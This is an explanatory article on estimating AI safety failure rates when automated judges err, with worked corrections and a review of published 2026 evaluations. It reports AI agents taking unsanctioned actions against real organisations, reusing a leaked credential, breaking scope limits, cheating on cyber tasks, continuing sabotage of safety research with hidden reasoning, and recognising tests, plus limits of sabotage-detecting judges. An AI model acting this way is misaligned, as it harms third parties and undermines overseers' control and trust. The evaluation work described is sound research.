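The uncorrected marks put the wrong model ahead. The shared correction increased the error from 17.5 to 37.8 points with Mistral Large as the judge and from 16.3 to 26.6 with Gemma 4 31B, and it appeared to rule out any advantage for Gemma. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its estimates were still too high by about 10 points with Mistral Large and 9 with Gemma 4 31B. Both judges were much worse at scoring Gemma's answers than Qwen's. For Mistral Large, J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

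Fiedler recommends that testers measure J for each model and report the difference between the models with its interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a calibration set, but sharing may be unsafe even if it includes zero. On mathematics questions, the intervals for the difference in J included zero and the two models were almost equally accurate, yet the shared correction put Gemma behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero.

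Two models can have the same J even if the scorer's error rates differ between them. Suppose models A and B both fail 4% of the time. The scorer has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity on A, and 93% sensitivity and 94% specificity on B, so J is 0.87 for both. It marks 6.5% of A's responses and 9.5% of B's as failures. If the tester corrects both figures with A's error rates, the estimated failure rates are 4.0% for A and 7.4% for B. When failures are rare, comparing the specificities directly is more useful than comparing J, because a few extra false alarms per hundred passes can outnumber all the real failures.

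Sharing a calibration set therefore reduces labeling by less than it otherwise would, because the tester needs some labels from every model to find out whether sharing is acceptable.

### Reviewing the responses that the scorer passed

A reviewer has to read many unmarked responses to put a low limit on how many failures the scorer missed. Suppose a reviewer reads 100 of the 940 unmarked email responses and finds no failures. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate among unmarked responses is 2.95%, so the scorer may have missed up to about 28 failures. (The limit is 26 if the claim concerns only these 940 responses, since the reviewer has read a sizeable part of them.) If 36 of the 60 marked responses are real failures, the total could be as high as 64, or 6.4% of all responses, and the scorer's sensitivity could be as low as 56%. To lower the limit from 28 missed failures to 10, the reviewer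 would have to read about 280 unmarked responses and find no failures.

A tester with 200 labels to spend can use them well by reviewing all 60 marked responses and a random 140 of the others, as in the blinded review described earlier. Suppose the reviewers confirm 36 of the marks and find one failure among the 140. Each of the 140 again counts as 6.7 responses, so the estimate is

(36 + 1 × 6.7)/1,000 = 4.3%

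One failure in 140 gives a 95% interval of 0.02% to 3.9%, which allows for between 0 and 37 missed failures. The total is therefore between 36 and 73, or 3.6% to 7.3% of the 1,000 responses.

This gives a more precise estimate than labeling a simple random sample of the same size, which would include only about 12 of the marked responses. If the scorer correctly marked 36 failures and missed 4, the typical margin on the failure rate for these 1,000 responses is about ±0.9 points when the tester samples marked and unmarked responses separately, and ±2.4 points when the estimate uses 200 random labels alone.

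Without the weights, the scorer would appear to catch 36 of 37 failures (a sensitivity of 97%) and wrongly mark 24 of 163 passes as failures (a specificity of 85%). The Rogan–Gladen formula would then give an impossible failure rate of −10.6%. With each of the 140 responses counted 6.7 times, the sensitivity is 84% and the specificity 97.5%, and the formula gives 4.3% again.

Ravikumar also used the judge's verdicts to choose which titles people would label, then reweighted the labels to match the full set. For films, the Rogan–Gladen correction had produced negative rates, which are impossible. The estimate anchored to the human labels was 1.2%, with a wide interval of 0.6% to 7.2%.

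### Error rates with the wrong denominator

Some reports publish error rates that testers can't put directly into these formulas. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus with harmful requests in English and Hausa, phrased in the past, present or future tense or with a mixture of times. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked 933 of the 1,440 responses (64.8%) as unsafe. To check the judge, two experts labelled 270 randomly chosen responses.

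Said and Sani report a false-positive rate of 3.7% and a false-negative rate of 9.6%. These are 10 and 26 responses divided by all 270, not by the numbers of responses that are really safe and really unsafe. The paper doesn't print the full counts, but only one set fits all its figures, including the 94.4% of the judge's "unsafe" marks that the experts confirmed:

| | Experts: unsafe | Experts: safe |
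|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 167 | 10 |
| Judge: safe | 26 | 67 |

The judge marked 10 of 77 safe responses as unsafe (13.0%) and missed 26 of 193 unsafe ones (13.5%). These counts give a Cohen's kappa of 0.692. Said and Sani report that figure as the agreement between their two experts, but it probably measures agreement between the judge and the human labels.

With the right denominators, the Rogan–Gladen correction raises the overall unsafe rate from 64.8% to 70.4%. The margin of error would be about ±6.5 points if all the responses were independent. Reweighting the labels by the judge's verdicts gives a similar rate, 71.0%.

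Said and Sani conclude that their unsafe rates are lower bounds, because the judge marked more unsafe responses as safe than safe responses as unsafe. That is plausible for the overall rate. But the judge marked 13.0% of safe responses as unsafe and 13.5% of unsafe responses as safe, and with those error rates it underestimates the unsafe rate only when the true rate is above about 49%. For future-tense requests, the judge marked 42.8% of responses as unsafe, and correcting for these errors lowers the rate to 40.5%. For Claude's responses to future-tense requests in Hausa, the correction lowers it from 23.3% to 14.1%. Using the published 3.7% and 9.6% as the error rates would instead raise the overall future-tense rate to 45.1%.

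These corrections assume that the judge makes the same errors in every tense and for every model, which may not be true. In a separate check of 150 responses, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o both rated Claude as safe 40% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated Gemini 3 Pro as safe 26% of the time and GPT-4o did so 18% of the time. Said and Sani suspect that the Gemini judge favors the related model. If so, a correction using error rates pooled over all three models would still make Gemini 3 Pro look safer than it is, and separate human labels would be needed for each model.

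### Combining scorer errors with repeated runs

The variance formulas above treat every response as independent, but repeated runs of the same request tend to give similar results, which lowers the effective sample size. The 1,440 responses in Said and Sani's test come from only 60 basic requests, so the margin of ±6.5 points is too narrow.

A tester can include both sources of uncertainty with the cluster bootstrap described earlier. In each round, the tester resamples whole requests together with their runs, marks and any human labels, then recalculates the scorer's error rates and the corrected failure rate. The middle 95% of the corrected rates is the 95% interval.

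If the labels come from a separate calibration set, the tester resamples that set separately from the test items in each round. To compare two versions of a model on the same requests, the tester draws the same requests for both. Fiedler does both of these, but doesn't study tests whose items are related to each other. Ravikumar resamples whole users, since each model recommended ten titles to each user and those ten are not independent. Ravikumar's intervals cover only the raw rates, so they don't account for the judge's errors.

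Suppose that in the email test, the correlation between runs of the same request is 0.5, and the tester has the 120 labels from before (100 passes and 20 failures), which are independent of each other. The margin of error on the corrected rate of 3.4% is then about ±6.6 percentage points. Treating the runs as independent would give ±4.1 points, and ignoring the scorer's errors would give ±4.8. Unlimited labels would narrow the margin only to ±5.5 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from having just 50 requests.

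The labels can also be clustered by request. If all 100 labelled passes come from five requests, the three false alarms might all be responses to one request with unusual wording, and the specificity on other requests could be quite different. Labelling two responses to each of the 50 requests takes the same amount of work and gives a better estimate.

Resampling can't account for missed failures if the reviewers found none in the 100 unmarked responses they read. The tester then has to add the possible 28 missed failures separately, which raises the upper limit on the failure rate by up to 2.8 percentage points.

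## Can readers check the safety results that are published?

To check a published failure rate, a reader needs to know how many items the tester used, how many times each one ran, what ended the runs, what scored them, and how many verdicts people reviewed, including passes. Several results from 2026 give enough of this information for a reader to redo the arithmetic. Most are from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, often before release.

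### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, AISI set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. The agents had internet access, and some of the models' safeguards were off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. That is 8.2% of runs, with a Wilson interval from 4.5% to 14% if the runs were independent. AISI catalogued 19 such actions, but dividing 19 by 122 would not give the failure rate, because some runs contained several actions.

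The total also combines figures for seven models. AISI gives the number of runs for two of them, and the other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five others together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |

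The difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is significant by Fisher's test (p ≈ 0.02), but the test assumes independent runs, and these runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. OpenAI (2026) also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another developer's agent had left in public. Material on the internet therefore carried over between runs, as leftover files can when a run doesn't start fresh.

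AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. In the extreme case, only one of the nine Mythos 5 runs went out of bounds without influence from another, and the chance that a fresh run starts such behavior would be about 1 in 43, or 2.3%, with an interval from 0.4% to 12%. Readers can't tell from the counts in the post where the rate lies between 2.3% and 21%.

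Some of the runs also used a faulty prompt, which led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the permitted scope. AISI saw the behavior under correct instructions too, but the post doesn't show how many of the ten runs used the faulty prompt.

AISI also stopped the evaluation when it discovered the incident, rather than after a planned number of runs. Stopping because of a failure tends to inflate the observed rate. If AISI had stopped exactly at the tenth run with an unsanctioned action, the standard correction would give 9/121, or 7.4%. Cutting off runs in progress lowers the rate, because an interrupted agent has less time to break the rules. Both effects are probably small compared with the effect of dependence between runs.

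All 122 runs used one of two simulated networks. If the correlation between runs on the same network were 0.5, the 122 runs would support a general claim about cyber tests roughly as well as four independent runs. AISI makes no such claim and says it can't yet tell how likely the behavior is in other contexts. The incident is strong evidence that the behavior can happen, because one confirmed case is enough to show that.

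### No sabotage in 297 scenarios

Readers need the denominator even more when a result is zero. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes 297 scenarios in which a model works as a research agent inside an AI company and has chances to do safety work badly on purpose. AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and found no unprompted sabotage.

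If each model ran each of the 297 scenarios once and the scenarios were independent, the 95% upper bound on each model's sabotage rate would be 1.0%. But the scenarios vary in only a few features: the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatens the tested model's continued operation. Scenarios that share a purpose may well produce the same behavior. If the 297 scenarios provided only as much information as 30 independent ones, the bound would be 9.5%. The post doesn't report the number of runs per scenario. More runs would tighten the bound mainly for these scenarios, not for other research tasks.

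The bound also assumes that the scorer catches every case. Judge models scored the transcripts and flagged some as sabotage. After reading the flagged transcripts, AISI attributed the flags to judge errors. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier round with three Claude models and GPT-5 in more detail. In that round, people read a subset of the flagged transcripts and found that all of those were false alarms. Reviewing flagged transcripts can't reveal sabotage that the judge missed.

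Souly and colleagues say they struggled to tune the judge because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on. The judge's sensitivity is therefore the largest unknown in the result. If the judge caught only half of all sabotage, the 1.0% bound would become 2.0%. AISI could estimate the sensitivity by testing the judge on planted cases, and it already has suitable material from a second test. In that test, AISI had another model write realistic histories of sabotage in progress, cut them off at various points, and checked whether the tested model continued the sabotage.

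Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. Detecting a difference between 7% and 3% with 80% power takes about 460 independent runs of each model. Test cases cut from the same history are not independent, so the actual number needed is higher.

A reader can sometimes work out a minimum number of runs from the percentages. Among the cases of continued sabotage that AISI examined, the models' stated reasoning differed from what they showed the user in 65% for Mythos Preview and in 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A rate that rounds to 5% requires at least 19 cases (1/19 = 5.3%). If one of those two models had 19 cases of continued sabotage, and continued sabotage in at most 4.5% of its runs, it must have had at least 420 runs. The sample was probably not tiny, though this reasoning fails if AISI averaged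 the percentages differently.

Even the definition of a run can be unclear in such tests. In the earlier round, the model playing the user could rewind a conversation and try again, often after a refusal, so one scenario could have several branches. Suppose the tested model mentions that it might be in a test in only the first of three branches. The rate for that scenario is 100% if any branch counts, 0% if only the last one counts, and 33% if the branches are averaged. Souly and colleagues report which of these methods they use. For sabotage, they counted a scenario if it occurred in any branch, which is the strictest choice.

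Summaries tend to omit such details. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*, a short post on the earlier round, reports "no instances of research sabotage" but doesn't mention that people had read only some of the flagged transcripts. It warns that a sophisticated model might sabotage research only when confident of success. In the later round, all four models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked, so a low upper bound on the rate of sabotage in the test may not apply to the companies' own research.

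### Percentages without counts

AISI also compared how often three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards off, attacked software outside the scope of a simulated security test. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

The article doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't tell how strong the evidence for a difference is. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits 29.2% and 6.3% is 48, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by GPT-5.6 Sol. Fisher's test then gives p ≈ 0.006. But 7 of 24 runs and 1 of 16 runs round to the same percentages, and p is then about 0.11. Neither calculation accounts for scenarios that the runs share.

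The headline can also lead readers to match the 29.2% figure to the wrong condition. That figure appears to come from runs before AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still "occasionally" completed attacks after the change. The rate under the clearer instructions is a better measure of whether the model obeys an explicit limit.

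When OpenAI launched Astra, it ranked the same two models in the opposite order to AISI. It tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra did so in "0% of cases". If Astra had 50 clean runs, the upper bound on its rate would be 5.8%, and with 299 it would be 1%. Both bounds are well below AISI's 29.2%, so neither would explain the contradiction. The two tests use different items and settings, and a model can stay within limits in one kind of scenario and break them in another. "More aligned" is best read as a claim about OpenAI's scenarios until someone runs both tests on both models under the same conditions.

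Publishing the count behind one percentage can help readers interpret the others reported with it. AISI measured how often five models cheated in cyber tasks, either by taking prohibited actions or by using shortcuts around the intended solution. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

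Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a suite of 95 narrow cyber tasks, and AISI averages recent models over five runs in its charts of such tasks. Since 95 × 5 = 475, the cheating test probably consisted of five runs of each task. If so, the margin of error on GPT-5.4's 14.1% is ±3.1 points with independent runs and ±5.4 points with a correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task.

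With 475 runs per model, the gap of 6.3 points between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview would be 3.1 standard errors if the runs were independent, and 1.8 with the same correlation of 0.5 between runs of the same task. The gap of 1.2 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 is well within the noise in both cases. If the models tend to cheat on the same tasks, a paired comparison would be more precise, but it requires the results for each task. Publishing those results in a table of 95 rows, one per task, would help readers more than reporting the rates to another decimal place.

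### Ten or twelve runs on one network

Long agent tests often have about ten runs. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed one of AISI's simulated attacks, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts and another, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. These tests measure capability, but developers and governments use them to decide which safeguards a model needs.

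The model completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 31% to 83% for its success rate. It completed the second attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but the difference is not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.37), so these results can't show that the second attack is harder for the model. GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts in an earlier test, and that difference doesn't clearly separate the two models either (p ≈ 0.17). The counts do establish that both models can complete "The Last Ones" at least sometimes.

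A later result shows that a few runs can provide strong evidence when the difference between models is large. In December 2026, AISI reported on "Zero Energy", a simulated company network with stronger defences. According to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an infrastructure fault cut the twelfth short, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

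Twelve successes in 12 runs put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this network above 78% with 95% confidence. The lower bound for GPT-6 Astra is 76% if the interrupted run is left out and 66% if it counts as a failure. Readers can make both calculations because AISI disclosed the interrupted run. Even if the older GPT-5.6 Sol had only two runs and failed both, the difference from 12 successes in 12 runs would be significant (p ≈ 0.01).

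The remaining uncertainty comes from testing on only one network. A setup error affected the whole test by starting the models in a better position than AISI intended, so another 100 runs would have repeated the same advantage. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists further limits that AISI published: no security team responded to the intrusion, one of the usual Windows protections was off, and the network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A reader can judge how far the result extends better from these caveats than from the interval.

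### What the public accounts disclose

The table covers AISI's own accounts of the incident and the sabotage tests. AISI published a technical report with the incident post and a full paper with the April post.

| | Incident post | Sabotage post, April 2026 | Sabotage case study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | Two simulated networks | 297 scenarios | Combinations of four features, with no total in the text |
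| Runs | 122 in all, and separate totals for two of seven models | Not in the post | Not in the text |
| What ended the runs | Discovery of the incident | Not in the post | Not in the text |
| Scorer | Automated scan of transcripts | Judge models | Judge model with criteria for each scenario |
| Human review | Expert analysis alongside the scan | Manual review of the flagged results | Manual review of a subset of flagged transcripts |
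| Scorer's sensitivity | Not in the post | Not in the post | Not in the text |

All three omit sensitivity, the share of real failures that the judge catches, which matters most when the main result is that no failures were found. By contrast, the AI Security Leaderboard's breakdown of 600 human labels, discussed earlier, was detailed enough for readers to work out how many real failures the judge had missed.

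The rule for when to stop repeating a test may soon need more attention. AISI has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps running a test where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. Ordinary confidence intervals assume that the number of runs was fixed in advance. A report that uses such a tool therefore has to state its stopping rule and the kind of interval it gives, or readers who recompute the interval will use the wrong method.

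### What Anthropic recommends

Anthropic published its own recommendations for safety tests on 13 November 2026, a date given by Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. In the company's words, "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, gives the main points:

- Measure whether responses make harm more or less likely, and not only what the model can do or how often it refuses. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals and fail people in a crisis.
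- Count refusals of harmless requests as well as help with harmful ones.
- Test long conversations, because people often get harmful information by escalating gradually.
- Have measurement specialists and experts on the harm design the test together.
- Check automated scorers against human experts.
- Report statistical uncertainty, and document the configuration so that others can reproduce the result.

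The last two recommendations would fix many of the gaps described here, but only if developers carry them out in detail. A developer could satisfy the wording of "check the scorer against experts" by having experts confirm 20 flagged responses, and of "report uncertainty" by giving an interval that treats 20 runs of each item as independent. A version that readers could check would require developers to report the four counts that compare the scorer with the human labels for each model, and the number of items alongside the number of runs. It would also require them to state whether the interval covers only the fixed test questions or the wider universe of similar ones, a distinction NIST makes.

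*What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic's guidance for a grant programme on users' wellbeing, asks applicants to state precisely what counts as a pass or a fail, explain why it matters, and note gaps in the evidence. The same standard would also be useful for Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7, which reports "low rates of concerning behavior".

### Why developers publish less

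Cost is a good reason to make few runs, but it doesn't explain why a developer would omit the number of runs, which is free to publish. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At those prices, 59 runs would cost about $9,900 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $25,300 for GPT-6 Astra. A large developer can afford that, though the time may matter shortly before a release, and having experts read the transcripts can cost far more than the runs.

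The case for secrecy is stronger for the test items themselves. Publishing the scenarios would let developers train on them, deliberately or by accident, and some transcripts contain instructions that could help an attacker. But a developer can publish the number of scenarios, the number of runs of each, the stopping rule and the scorer's error rates without revealing the scenarios or transcripts. It can also publish the results for each scenario under a neutral label such as "scenario 14", which would let readers calculate clustered intervals and paired comparisons without seeing the prompts.

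Contracts can restrict outside testers too. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR discloses this at the top of the post, but readers can't tell what it would have contained without that requirement. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between evaluators and the companies they assess. An agreement signed before testing could guarantee the evaluator's right to publish all counts and still protect confidential details of the model.

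Developers also point out that a model can change until its release, so early results may not describe the final product. That is a reason to label results clearly. Souly and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of Opus 4.5. When the snapshot was unavailable for one comparison, they used the released model and noted the switch beside the chart. OpenAI keeps a dated list of changes to its report on GPT-6 Astra. An entry for 22 September 2026 records corrected scores on the health benchmark HealthBench, after the company found a misconfiguration in the earlier tests. Such a record lets readers tell whether a later difference comes from a new model or a repaired test.

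Some critics doubt that better reporting would be enough. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make results informative outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, added that systems of several agents have many more sources of variance than single models. Reporting full counts can't solve either problem, but it lets outsiders see how many settings a test covered and how much the results varied between them.
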